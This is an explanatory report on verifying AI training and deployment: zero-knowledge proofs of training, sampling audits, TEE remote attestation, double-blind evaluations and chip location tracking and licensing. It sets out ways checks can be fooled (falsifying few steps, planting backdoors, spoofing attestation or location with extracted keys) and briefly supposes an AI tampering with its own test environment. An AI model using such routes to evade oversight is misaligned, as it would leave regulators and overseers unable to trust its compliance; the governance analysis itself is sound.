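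| Genesis proof | Under 0.01% | Estimated |
| Proofs of random samples | 0.33% | Estimated |
| Running attestation | Negligible | Estimated |
| Total | About 2–10% | |

The largest item also has the strongest evidence, although the measurements come from a model about one-sixtieth the size. The slowdown was 1.6% with texts of 2,048 tokens and 8.2% with texts of 8,192, so training on longer texts would probably slow down more. The test used only one way of dividing the work between GPUs. Large runs often also split single matrix products across the GPUs in a server. With existing software, making these split calculations repeatable cut the bandwidth between those GPUs by 64% to 89%. The team thinks custom software could avoid most of this loss, but has not written it.

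Proving costs little in the table because the auditor asks for few large proofs. On 1,024 GPUs at $2 per GPU-hour, proving a full step would take about seven hours and cost $14,000, while proving one operation would take 20 seconds and cost $12. The 0.33% pays for 10,000 proofs of single operations, 500 of single layers, 100 of six consecutive layers and 10 of full steps. These estimates assume that each GPU can handle a million equations a second, which the researchers admit may be optimistic.

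The prices also apply to a step whose matrices hold 2,048 tokens. A run of this size involves about 15.6 trillion tokens, so each of 100,000 steps would process about 156 million, spread over thousands of GPUs. The weight update adds up contributions from all of these tokens. The $14,000 therefore seems to cover only a small part of a step, and proving the whole update could cost much more.

### What random checks can catch

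Suppose a developer falsifies a fraction f of the training steps, and the auditor fully checks k steps at random. The chance of catching at least one false step is

1 − (1 − f)^k.

If the developer falsifies 1% of the steps, 300 checks give 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. The length of the run makes almost no difference, so 300 checks do as well for a million steps as for ten thousand. The fraction matters a great deal:

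| Share of steps falsified | Checks for a 95% chance of detection | Cost at $14,000 per check |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | $0.4 million |
| 1% | 299 | $4.2 million |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | $42 million |

If the developer falsifies one step in a run of a million, an auditor who checks 300 steps has a 0.03% chance of finding it. To have a 95% chance, the auditor would have to check 950,000 steps. Proving every step of a 100,000-step run would cost about $1.4 billion, 14 times the training budget.

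The 0.33% budget covers only ten full steps, which would give about a one-in-ten chance of catching cheating in 1% of steps. The 10,000 checks of single operations make up for this if the false steps are wrong throughout. But a more careful cheat could alter just one of the 126 layers in 1% of the steps. At most one check in 12,600 would then land on an altered layer, so the 10,000 checks would have at most a 55% chance of detecting the cheating.

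Sampling is therefore good enough for rules about quantities, such as the number of operations, the number of tokens or the share of the data that came from a certain source. A developer can't break these rules by much without falsifying many steps. But sampling isn't good enough for rules that a developer can break in one step or a few. Swapping in another model's weights takes one step, and a few might be enough to train a model on a prohibited biological sequence or to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a secret phrase triggers.

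Hardware faults make a single failed check harder to interpret. GPUs occasionally produce a wrong number without warning, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect between a hundred and a thousand such errors in a run of this size. An honest developer could therefore fail a check, and because no statistical test can yet distinguish faults from cheating, a dishonest developer could blame the hardware.

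### Ready by 2029?

The researchers expect a deployable proof of concept in about 36 months, or mid-2029, compared with six to ten years for new chips with built-in verification. The riskiest of the thirteen open problems they list concerns the backward pass. Nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of a language model's full backward pass in the GPU's own number formats. Their first target is a model with a million parameters, about 400,000 times smaller than Llama 3.1 405B. If that fails, they would have to redesign the protocol.

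Even if it succeeds, the design would not cover many of today's frontier runs:

- **Mixture-of-experts models** send each token to a few specialised parts of the network. The model makes these choices as it runs, so the developer would have to commit to them and prove them too. FlashProve has since handled a model of this type, but only for inference.
- **Reinforcement learning** trains a model on its own answers, according to how well they score. A proof would have to cover the generation of the answers and the scoring as well as the training. The team suggests starting with tasks that have fixed rules for scoring, such as code that must pass a test.
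- **Training across several data centres** may use network links that belong to different companies, and the auditor could not put a tap on all of them.
- **Traffic inside a server** never reaches the taps. The team hopes that GPUs could one day hash this traffic themselves and sign the result, but current models do not offer the necessary functions at full speed.

The team calls these additions rather than redesigns, which may be right in principle, but a single frontier run can involve all four. A demonstration on a dense model in one data centre seems possible by 2029 if the backward pass works and someone pays for the engineering. A system that covers leading developers' runs will probably take longer, and the developers will have changed their methods again by then.

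Other proposals avoid waiting for zero-knowledge proofs to become practical. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* makes them a tentative plan B, in case they mature. Under its plan A, machines in an isolated facility would examine random samples of the committed records. The fast version of Liu and Sharma's system in *Training Witnesses* (2026) also does without zero-knowledge proofs. It records a compact fingerprint of the weights at every update and replays a random selection of updates to check whether they give the recorded result. On a model with two billion parameters, this lengthened training by at most 19% and increased memory use by at most 11%. However, the system relies on a scrambled program on the developer's own machine, and assumes that the developer cannot forge the program's behaviour.

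### Proving less

Fine-tuning is much easier to prove than pre-training because it takes far fewer steps and may change only a small add-on to the model. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), Akgül, Borg and colleagues tie such proofs to a data policy. The developer commits to a list of data sources with their licences and quotas, such as a limit of 5% of the examples from a certain source. The proof shows that the developer started from a public model, followed the declared procedure and kept within the quotas. It can also hide which examples went into each step.

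Proving a step took 17 to 31 seconds, so a thousand steps would take five to nine hours. The system combines all the step proofs into one, which takes less than a fifth of a second to check. Unlike the random checks above, it covers every step, so a single undeclared example would invalidate the proof. But the system requires simplified arithmetic, which made the model's predictions slightly worse. As Xia and colleagues point out, the paper does not report the size of the model, so it is hard to tell how much computation the method would need for a large one. The proof also does not verify that the list of sources is accurate, so pirated books labelled as licensed would still pass.

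Another approach is to test the finished model instead of checking its training. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system in which the developer commits to the final weights before the auditor selects the test texts, so the developer can't tune the model to the test. The developer then proves how well the model predicts those texts. A regulator could use this to check how strongly a model favours a refusal after a dangerous request. An unusually good score on one text suggests that the model was trained on it. The auditor might therefore notice a prohibited sequence that random checks of training steps would miss, although a model can learn from a text without memorising it.

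The team estimates that a proof for a text of 512 tokens takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with just over a billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Testing the larger model on a thousand texts would take one GPU a day and a half. The researchers got these figures by timing the main operations separately on artificial data and adding up the times, so a complete proof may take longer. The auditor also has to know the architecture, so one of the objections from 2025 applies again.

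*Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) explores a compromise in which the developer proves that the model is close to the best possible one for its committed data, however it was trained. This makes sense for simple statistical models with a single best solution, but nobody knows the best possible weights for a large language model.

A test of the finished model also cannot show how much computing was used to train it. Under a ban on large training runs, it may be easier to prove that a data centre is not doing one. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes checking for a property that ordinary inference has and frontier training necessarily lacks. A company could then show that it was obeying the ban without revealing its models or interrupting its service to customers.

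## What does remote attestation prove about the software on a machine?

In remote attestation, a chip records which software it loaded and signs the record with a key that the machine's operator cannot reach. The verifier only has to check the signature and compare the record with what it expected, but it must trust the chip's maker. A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust the prover's machines, but making one takes many times more computing than the work it covers, and far more than remote attestation.

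The record comes from a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor that keeps its code and data hidden even from the operator. Confidential computing means running workloads inside TEEs. Gloria Z explains that early TEEs had little memory and needed specially written programs. Current server processors from AMD and Intel can protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, which can run ordinary software. A virtual machine protected this way is called a confidential virtual machine.

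### One attestation from start to finish

WhatsApp encrypts messages so that its owner, Meta, cannot read them, but it also offers AI summaries of unread messages. To do both, Meta runs the AI models in confidential virtual machines. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) describes the system in enough detail to follow one attestation from the factory to a user's phone.

For remote attestation, AMD fuses a different secret number into each processor. A small security processor on the chip combines this secret with the version numbers of the chip's firmware (its built-in software) to produce a private signing key. AMD issues a certificate for the matching public key. Because the key depends on the versions, a chip with old, flawed firmware cannot sign as if it had the latest update.

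When Meta starts a virtual machine, the security processor hashes the software that the machine loads first: its firmware, the core of its operating system, the start-up settings and a small start-up program. The resulting hash is called the measurement. The start-up program contains the hash of the rest of the operating system and checks it before going on. The operating system then checks the AI software and the model in the same way. Other systems keep a running value and update it at each stage:

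new measurement = H(old measurement, hash of the next component).

Either way, a change to any covered file produces a different measurement or makes a later check fail.

While the virtual machine runs, the processor encrypts everything it writes to main memory. Each virtual machine has its own encryption key, which never leaves the chip in readable form, so Meta's administrators see only scrambled data.

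When a phone connects, it sends a fresh random number. The virtual machine creates a new pair of keys for this connection, and the security processor signs a report that contains the measurement, the firmware versions, and hashes that cover the random number and the new public key. The random number prevents anyone from replaying an old report. The public key prevents the operator from showing the phone a report from a genuine machine and then reading the phone's messages on another, because only the virtual machine that obtained the report has the private key to decrypt them.

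The phone then checks the signatures. AMD signs the chip's key with an intermediate key, and signs the intermediate key with its root key. The WhatsApp app contains a copy of the public root key, which is the root of trust for the chain. The app also checks that the measurement appears in a log kept by Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, and that Meta has not withdrawn that version. The phone sends messages only after all these checks pass.

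A model's owner can use the same check when it runs the model on someone else's machines. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes an arrangement in which the owner supplies encrypted weights and releases the decryption key only after the attestation succeeds. Users separately check that the machine is running the promised software. The operator then handles the weights and the prompts but cannot read either.

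### Adding the GPUs

Large models run mostly on GPUs, so a protected CPU isn't enough. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* distinguishes AI chips that have their own built-in protection from those that rely on a protected CPU as a bridge. Nvidia has built protection into its GPUs since the H100. Each GPU has its own key and produces a signed report, which the virtual machine compares with reference values from Nvidia. In WhatsApp's system, the virtual machine shuts down if the report and the reference values don't match. Otherwise, the CPU and GPU set up an encrypted channel, and the GPU locks the debugging connections that could expose its data.

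When a model needs several GPUs, they exchange data over fast links that the H100 does not encrypt. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, encrypts them. The generation after that, Vera Rubin, extends the protection to a rack of 72 GPUs, and Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* promises close to normal speed. Vera Rubin went into production in 2026, according to Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories*.

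Detailed measurements exist for Blackwell. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same workloads on one server with the protections switched on and off:

| Workload | Loss of speed |
|---|---|
| One GPU, well-configured software | Under 1% |
| A 229-billion-parameter model on four GPUs | About 1.5% |
| The same model on eight GPUs | About 3% |
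| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |
| Poorly configured software, or long prompts with short answers | 30–40% |

The GPU's arithmetic runs at full speed, and almost all of the slowdown comes from encrypting communication. Each command from the CPU to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer. In one test, a model skeleton needed about 181 commands for each step of text generation, and a step took 6.4 milliseconds instead of 2.6. When the software bundled the commands, the slowdown fell to 4%. Training slows down more because the GPUs constantly exchange results over the encrypted links.

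Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai, measured speed but did not test whether the protections hold. Slowdown is no longer a strong objection to using attestation when answering users' requests. But Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between servers, so we can infer little from their results about the slowdown in a frontier training run spread over thousands of servers.

### Services in use

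Several large companies already offer private AI services built this way. Apple launched Private Cloud Compute on its own chips in 2024. In June 2026 it began extending the service to Nvidia GPUs and Intel processors in Google's data centres, and the full set of protections were to follow over the summer. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple's devices will trust only software that Apple has signed, and Apple will publish all the programs for inspection.

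Businesses can rent similar machines. Google Cloud's Confidential Space lets several organisations combine data without showing it to each other or to Google. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) announced that the service now supports H100 GPUs. Tech Edition lists eleven cloud providers that are adopting Nvidia's version of confidential computing, including Microsoft Azure, CoreWeave and IBM Cloud.

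These services show that attestation can work for ordinary users, who never see the certificates. They also show that what the measured software does matters more than whether the service is called "private". When WhatsApp's assistant needs to search the web, the model writes a query of up to 100 characters, and the virtual machine sends it unencrypted to Meta, which passes it to a search engine. Meta does not attach the user's identity, and users can see the queries and switch the feature off. The attestation is still valid because the measured program is meant to send those queries.

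### Secret questions for a secret model

Attestation could solve a confidentiality problem in AI evaluation. If evaluators send their test questions to a developer, the questions may end up in the training data of the next model. If the developer sends its model weights to the evaluators, the weights may leak.

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a solution that OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, tested in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). Each side prepared its real material and a fake version in the same format. A researcher wrote the evaluation code using the fakes, and both sides read and approved it. They checked the attestation of a protected machine with an H100 on Microsoft's cloud, then sent the machine the real model and questions over encrypted connections. The machine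 ran the approved code, sent the results to the researcher and shut down.

The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Moving the data, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and agreeing on the code took most of the rest. The "secrets" were the old public model GPT-2 and five rows of a public biology dataset, and the researcher could see the model's full architecture. The pilot showed that two organisations could complete the procedure, but, as OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges, it protected nothing confidential.

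A test with real secrets followed in August 2026. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports that the evaluation group AVERI tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on unpublished questions about dangers including weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own questions. Google could not see the questions or the model's answers, and the evaluators could not see the model's weights.

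This time the code was also confidential, so neither side could read all of it. The plan was to let each side black out parts of its code, while software confirmed that those parts used only functions from an agreed public list. None of the functions on the list could send data out of the machine. Google's code for running Gemini used functions that were not on the list, and rewriting it would have taken too long, so AVERI accepted that it could not inspect everything.

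Google also supplied the cloud, and its own services signed and verified the attestation report. An evaluator who suspected Google of wanting to copy the questions would still have had to trust Google for much of the process. Confidential Space customers can now have Intel verify the reports instead, which would reduce that reliance on Google. NIST is working with OpenMined on similar evaluations, which are meant to inform voluntary standards.

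### The same check for a regulator

A regulator could use attestation much as a phone does. Suppose a rule requires that only approved models serve the public and that a filter screen every request. The regulator tests the model and records the hash of its weights. It also reads the program that runs the model, or has an auditor read it, to make sure no request can bypass the filter. It then works out which measurements the approved software should produce. After that, it can connect to the service at any time, send a random number and compare the signed report with the expected measurements. The report contains hashes and version numbers, but no prompts or answers.

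Microsoft already does something close to this for its customers. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes how Microsoft's confidential AI service publishes a policy naming the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and the system prompt (the instructions a model receives before each conversation). Gloria Z suggests that a company could let an outside auditor request reports from all its deployments. The auditor could use them to check that a government was not misusing AI.

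Companies often convert a model's weights to a less precise format before deploying it. This changes the hash, so the regulator has to test and record the converted version. The regulator also has to specify exactly how to hash the weights. If the procedure ignored the order of the layers, for example, two models that behave differently could have the same hash.

The operator also chooses which machine the regulator checks, so it could keep a few compliant machines for inspections and send users to others. Having every user's app run the check is safer, as WhatsApp's does for each session. WhatsApp also sends connections through an outside relay that hides the user's network address, so Meta cannot easily direct a chosen person to a particular machine. Even then, a valid report covers only one virtual machine, and a second one on the same hardware could be doing something else.

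Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) points out that attestation does nothing for security if the verifier only files the reports away. But a verifier that acts on a faulty report could reject working hardware worth millions. A regulator would need a way to tell a broken component from a forbidden program before ordering a service to shut down.

### What the measurement leaves out

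An attestation can be valid while the machine runs something it shouldn't if the measurement does not cover everything that affects the software. WhatsApp's Private Inference system had this problem before its launch. Trail of Bits, a security firm, audited the system and found 28 issues, eight of them high-severity (*What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, 2026).

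In one case, the virtual machine loaded some settings after the chip had taken the measurement. An insider at Meta could have used those settings to make the virtual machine run extra code, and phones would still have accepted the report. The measurement also left out the description of the available hardware, which the virtual machine gets from the operator's software. Phones also relied on the version number the firmware reported instead of the one in AMD's certificate. The original reports did not contain a random number from the phone, so an attacker who broke into one machine once could have reused its report indefinitely.

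Meta fixed all four of these. It resolved 16 of the 28 issues completely and four partly before launch, and left eight minor ones unfixed. Trail of Bits sees them as implementation mistakes, not flaws in the idea of a TEE, but expects other companies to make similar ones. A regulator therefore couldn't rely on an attestation without an audit of the system behind it, and that audit would have to keep up with changes. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) reports twelve weeks of effort for the review, and Meta releases a new version of the basic system every week.

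A complete measurement still describes only what the machine loaded. Someone who later exploits a bug in the operating system may be able to change the programs without changing the measurement. Trask and colleagues speculate that attestation could stop an advanced AI model that tampered with its own test environment, because the hash would no longer match. A hash taken at start-up would stay the same, so this would require software that keeps measuring while the model runs and that the model cannot tamper with.

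### From source code to the running program

A measurement is useful only once someone connects it to software that people have examined. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a tool called a compiler turns it into the program that the machine runs. The chip hashes this compiled program, so an auditor who has read the source code also needs to know that the program came from it.

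The best evidence is a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the same source code gets exactly the same program and the same hash. Trask and colleagues note that this makes cheating risky, because a single honest person can expose a substituted program by publishing a different result. In practice, small differences, such as the build date or a tool's version, can change the hash. Trail of Bits found that WhatsApp's system was not yet fully reproducible. Outsiders could not reproduce the operating system in Google's test either, because building it requires Google's private signing keys.

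A common substitute is to have a trusted service compile the program and sign a statement about the source code it used. This works if the service is honest and secure, but the verifier has to trust one more party.

Public logs help in a different way, because once Meta has to record every version with Cloudflare, it cannot give one user a special version without leaving a trace. The Trusted Computing Group warns that a log does not guarantee that anybody inspected the software. Meta makes its programs available to eligible researchers, but keeps its models and system prompts private and logs only their hashes. An outsider can see that a system prompt has changed, but not whether it now tells the model to ignore a safety rule. Auditors can see more. For example, the audit described by NCC Group (2025) covered the choice of models and the templates for the system prompts. A regulator could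 ask for the same access without making the prompts public.

### Whoever holds the vendor's keys

Every check in the WhatsApp example ends at AMD's root key. A dishonest vendor, or a thief who stole that key or the intermediate key below it, could certify a chip that does not exist. An ordinary computer could then sign a report containing any measurement. Meta says in its threat model that defeating the attestation this way would require collusion with its hardware suppliers, which it treats as out of scope.

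A company can make such a forgery harder to hide. After the audit, Meta began publishing the identities of its authorised machines in an outside log, where an extra machine would be easier to notice. Apple goes further in Google's data centres. It keeps a permanent record of all the hardware in the service, and for components that could leak users' data, the attestation depends on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. A forger would need the keys of both. This is safer than relying on a single company, although the same government might have power over both vendors.

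The vendor's firmware raises a similar problem because its source code is usually secret, so outsiders cannot rebuild it. Trask and colleagues are somewhat reassured that every customer gets the same firmware, which makes it hard for an operator to single out a victim. But a backdoor in it would affect every customer.

### When the prover owns the machine

Researchers have repeatedly broken the protections of TEEs, including through physical access to the machines. Vendors have fixed many of the weaknesses in software, but they do not promise to stop every attacker who can handle the hardware. According to Trail of Bits, AMD's threat model does not fully cover advanced physical attacks. AMD also excludes some side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from how a chip behaves. Intel takes a similar position on physical attacks. The H100 does not encrypt its own memory, so Meta relies partly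 on the chip's packaging and speed to make interception difficult.

For private AI services, guards and cameras can make up for much of this. Meta has good commercial reasons to protect its data centres against intruders and dishonest employees. But these measures do not protect a regulator against the company it wants to check, which may own the building, employ the guards and control the cameras.

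Attestation is more trustworthy when an AI developer rents machines in another company's data centre, because the developer has no physical access to the chips and the cloud provider has little reason to risk its business by helping one customer cheat. It is weakest when one company develops the model, runs the data centre and designs the chips, as Google does with its own AI processors, because the company is then vouching for itself.

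### Good enough to begin?

Gloria Z thinks the biggest obstacle to using TEEs in AI governance is that hardware is hard to audit. She expects that companies can fix software bugs and incomplete measurements with enough effort, but outsiders cannot look inside a finished chip or check how the vendor created and stored its keys. Anyone can study open designs for security chips, such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, and some are already in commercial products, but nobody can yet easily confirm that a factory followed the design. If a government inspector watched the production line, everyone else would still have to trust the inspector.

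Harack thinks confidential computing is probably good enough for commercial models, and he wrote in April 2026 that AI companies and safety institutes could already use the OpenMined approach at scale. That was optimistic at the time, since the pilot had protected only GPT-2 and five rows of data. The tests of Gemini have made his view more plausible, but they involved a small model on a single GPU, and the evaluators could not fully inspect the code.

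The disagreement is partly about how much protection is enough. Ansari (2026) argues in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that hardware for governance doesn't have to be tamper-proof as long as tampering leaves evidence, the standard nuclear inspectors use. Today's TEEs don't reliably meet even that standard on their own. If someone extracts a chip's key, the chip can keep producing valid reports that don't reveal the theft. The evidence would have to come from cameras, surprise inspections or seals on the servers.

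Harack has the stronger case when an AI developer rents its machines. To fake an attestation, the developer would need a serious software flaw or help from the cloud provider or chip maker, just to hide something like a switched-off filter. A regulator could reasonably start with these developers, using audited software and frequent checks. Gloria Z's objection is more serious when a developer owns its data centres, and hardest to answer when the prover is a state that can give orders to the chip maker.

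## Can a chip prove where it is and refuse unlicensed work?

Attestation can show which software a chip loaded, but not which country the chip is in. The US government wants to know the country because it restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers evade the restrictions by shipping chips through other countries. A location check uses a chip's secret key, as attestation does, and also measures how long the chip takes to reply.

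### Measuring distance by delay

Suppose an exporter says that a GPU is in a data centre in Singapore. The verifier uses a landmark server, a trusted computer at a known place, elsewhere in the city:

1. The landmark sends the GPU a fresh random number and starts a clock.
2. The GPU signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
3. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate.

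Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre. If a GPU's reply arrives after 2 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 400 km there and back, so the GPU is no more than about 200 km away by fibre. The true distance is usually shorter, because cables take detours and the GPU needs time to sign. A cautious verifier would allow 300 km, since radio signals travel faster through air than light does through fibre.

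Mainland China is more than 2,000 km from Singapore. Even by radio, a reply from there would take over 13 milliseconds, so a chip that replies to Singapore in 2 milliseconds can't be in mainland China. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that the method has worked in a demonstration on H100s. With several landmarks, each reply time places the GPU within a circle around that landmark, and the GPU must be where the circles overlap.

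The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which argues for location checks, gives their median accuracy as about 60 miles, so half of the estimates are further off. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate of about 20 miles at best from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The figures are compatible because the first describes a typical result and the second the best case. Either accuracy is enough to tell Singapore from Shanghai, but not to reliably tell apart two data centres in the same city. An error of 60 miles also matters in a place like Hanoi, which is less than 100 miles from China.

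The equipment is cheap by the standards of this field. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, finds signal delay the most promising way to locate chips. According to Ansari, IAPS researchers estimate that setting up and running several dozen landmarks would cost under $1 million over several years. Good accuracy worldwide would take more landmarks, though fewer than 500, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*. Existing chips have the hardware they need to communicate, so Nvidia could add the check with a firmware update. James Petrie, a former firmware engineer at Intel, told AI Frontiers that he did not think this would be much work.

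### Delays and borrowed keys

Extra delay can only widen the circle. If a congested network adds 10 milliseconds to the reply, the limit grows from 200 km to 1,200 km, and an honest data centre may fail to show which country it is in. The verifier can repeat the test and keep the fastest reply. Slow signing also widens the circle. The verifier could subtract a standard signing time, but then a cheat who signed faster could be up to 100 km beyond the limit for every millisecond saved.

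If the verifier treats reply times as estimates of distance, a cheat can shift the estimated position by adding a different delay for each landmark. Treating the times only as upper limits on distance prevents this, because nobody can make a signal arrive early.

The location check is only as reliable as the chip's protection of its key. Forwarding the landmark's challenge from Singapore to a GPU in Shanghai and back would take too long. But if someone extracts the GPU's key and copies it to an ordinary computer in Singapore, that computer can answer the landmark with a valid signature within 2 milliseconds.

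Even a correct location doesn't show who is using the chip. A company in China can rent a GPU in Malaysia over the internet, and the GPU will pass every location check. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the US Commerce Department issued rules in November 2026 meant to close this gap. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil.

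A smuggler can also block the signals or keep the GPU off the internet. The verifier then learns only that a chip has stopped responding, which is useful if the verifier has a list of the chips that should respond and can send an inspector to look for the missing one.

### What Fleet Intelligence collects

Nvidia, the main manufacturer of AI chips, has the largest scheme for tracking them. On 30 November 2026, it announced that it would require neoclouds (cloud firms that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. Customers can use the tool to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls. The tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Nvidia will also keep visiting customers' sites to check that chips are still there.

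The service was optional when Nvidia announced it in December 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia adds GPU tracking and a compliance chief before Huang faces Congress*, reports that the new programme departs from the company's earlier opposition to tighter controls. Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia has not given a start date, named the chips covered or explained what happens to firms that refuse. Nvidia also hasn't said how many of its GPUs are in use, so outsiders can't tell what share the 100,000 represent.

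The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server to send data to Nvidia's cloud service, where the customer can see it on a dashboard. The agent cannot change the server's settings, and Nvidia publishes the agent's source code so that customers can check what it sends. On Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs, the agent also collects signed measurements, which another Nvidia service checks daily or on demand. Older GPUs such as the H100 can send data, but Fleet Intelligence does not attest them.

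How the tool finds a chip's location is less clear. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*, citing Reuters, says the tool uses the delay between the GPU and Nvidia's servers and is about as accurate as looking up the location of an internet address. Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale*, which lists what the agent collects, includes the server's public internet address but no location or delay. Nvidia could measure the delay at its own end. If it relies on the internet address instead, a customer could mislead it by sending the data through a computer in another country.

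The list also includes each GPU's serial number, the server's name, its private network addresses, software versions, disk space, temperatures, power use, traffic between GPUs and how busy different parts of each GPU are. Nvidia receives all of this. The Bureau of Industry and Security sees records in audits, and Nvidia has not said whether it will share more.

### "In a permitted country" and nothing else

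An export official only needs to know that a chip is in a permitted location. Fleet Intelligence sends no prompts or model weights, but its data on GPU activity reveal far more than location. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from similar signals, such as power use, network traffic and memory activity. Nobody has systematically tested these classifiers on workloads designed to evade detection.

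A more private check could combine location tests with the zero-knowledge proofs described earlier. Each landmark would sign the reply time it measured. The owner would then prove that it holds these signatures for a chip on the manufacturer's list of exports, and that the distance limits implied by the reply times place the chip inside a permitted country. The proof could omit the chip's serial number, internet address and city, but it would need a tag unique to each chip that changes every month, so that an owner could not use one GPU in Singapore to pass the check for ten in Shanghai.

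Whoever runs the landmarks would still learn roughly where the chip is, because the landmarks have to exchange signals with it. Sending the signals through a relay would hide the chip's address but add to the delay that the landmarks measure. The regulator would therefore need an independent organisation to run the landmarks and keep their records private.

Fleet Intelligence falls far short of this. Nvidia designed it to help customers maintain their GPUs, so it collects temperatures and disk space. Only later did Nvidia make it an export-control tool. In Ansari's survey, the only location check with privacy features belongs to FlexHEG, a hardware design that had no working prototype in April 2026.

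### The Chip Security Act

Nvidia's requirement is company policy, so Nvidia could change it. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make tracking a legal duty. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of the Act becoming law, advanced chips sent abroad would need a "chip security mechanism" that can show whether someone has diverted them. The Commerce Department would choose the mechanism, which could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure. Options include timed signals and periodic inspections.

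Rehman, who has no legal training, makes two sensible criticisms of the Act. Owners who know when an inspection is coming can move chips before the inspectors arrive. The Act is also slow, because the department would have two years to assess stronger mechanisms and up to two more to require them. The same version would let the department record the location and user of every exported advanced chip. Rehman wants this record to be compulsory because it could later help verify a treaty. It would also show one government where much of the world's AI computing is located.

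The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, opposed the Act in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor, says Nvidia's own staff told him that tracking was feasible. He described their reaction in technical discussions as "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises an interview in MIT Technology Review. The staff put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when asked to confirm his account.

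Foster's story is hearsay, but less than three weeks later Nvidia announced that it would require a tracking tool for a whole class of customers. That makes it hard to argue that identifying the country a chip is in is infeasible. A fairer objection is that the system hasn't been tested against smugglers who stand to make millions from beating it. The demonstration on H100s shows only that the timing works.

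The Act's best chance of passing soon is as part of the annual defence bill. On 3 December 2026, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott backed the chip measures that committee members wanted to add, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The text of the US House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) followed on 8 December. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) report in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that it includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips, and that the House could vote that week. They do not say which tracking methods would count, so the details may differ from the March version. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told them the bill would also make the Commerce Department require licences for remote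 access to AI chips.

### Permits that expire

Tracking lets a government detect that a chip has gone missing, but it doesn't stop the chip from working. Foster says he will introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU. Hardware could enforce such a rule by running at full speed only with a valid permit.

Researchers at RAND, a policy research organisation, call one version offline licensing, because the chip can check its permit without an internet connection. It could work like this:

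1. The chip produces a random number, and its owner sends the number to a licensing authority.
2. If the authority approves, it signs a permit containing the number and an allowance, such as 30 days of use.
3. The chip checks the signature with a public key stored in its hardware. The random number stops the owner from using an old permit again.
4. The chip subtracts from the allowance as it works. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip slows down or stops.

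In the RAND scheme, as Ansari describes it, a GPU without a valid permit runs at 1% of its normal performance. A smuggler with 10,000 such GPUs would have the computing power of 100 licensed ones. The idea resembles Intel On Demand, a commercial product that unlocks extra features in a processor.

Whoever holds the private signing key decides which chips work. The key holder could be the manufacturer, an export agency or an international body. It learns which chip requested a permit and when. If the allowance counts operations, it also learns how heavily the owner uses the chip. It learns nothing about the prompts, data or model.

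A permit for a single chip is a poor way to enforce a limit on a training run. An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed performs about 10^21 operations in 30 days, so 10,000 of them perform about 10^25, the EU's threshold. Each chip would have a valid one-month permit and no record of the others. The authority would have to limit how many permits it gave to one owner, or the chips would have to keep a shared count.

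The signing key would also be a tempting target, because a thief could use it to issue permits to smuggled chips. An attacker who knocked the licensing service offline could shut down computing for everyone, including hospitals and banks, once existing permits ran out. Longer permits would reduce the danger from an outage, but they would also let smuggled chips work for longer.

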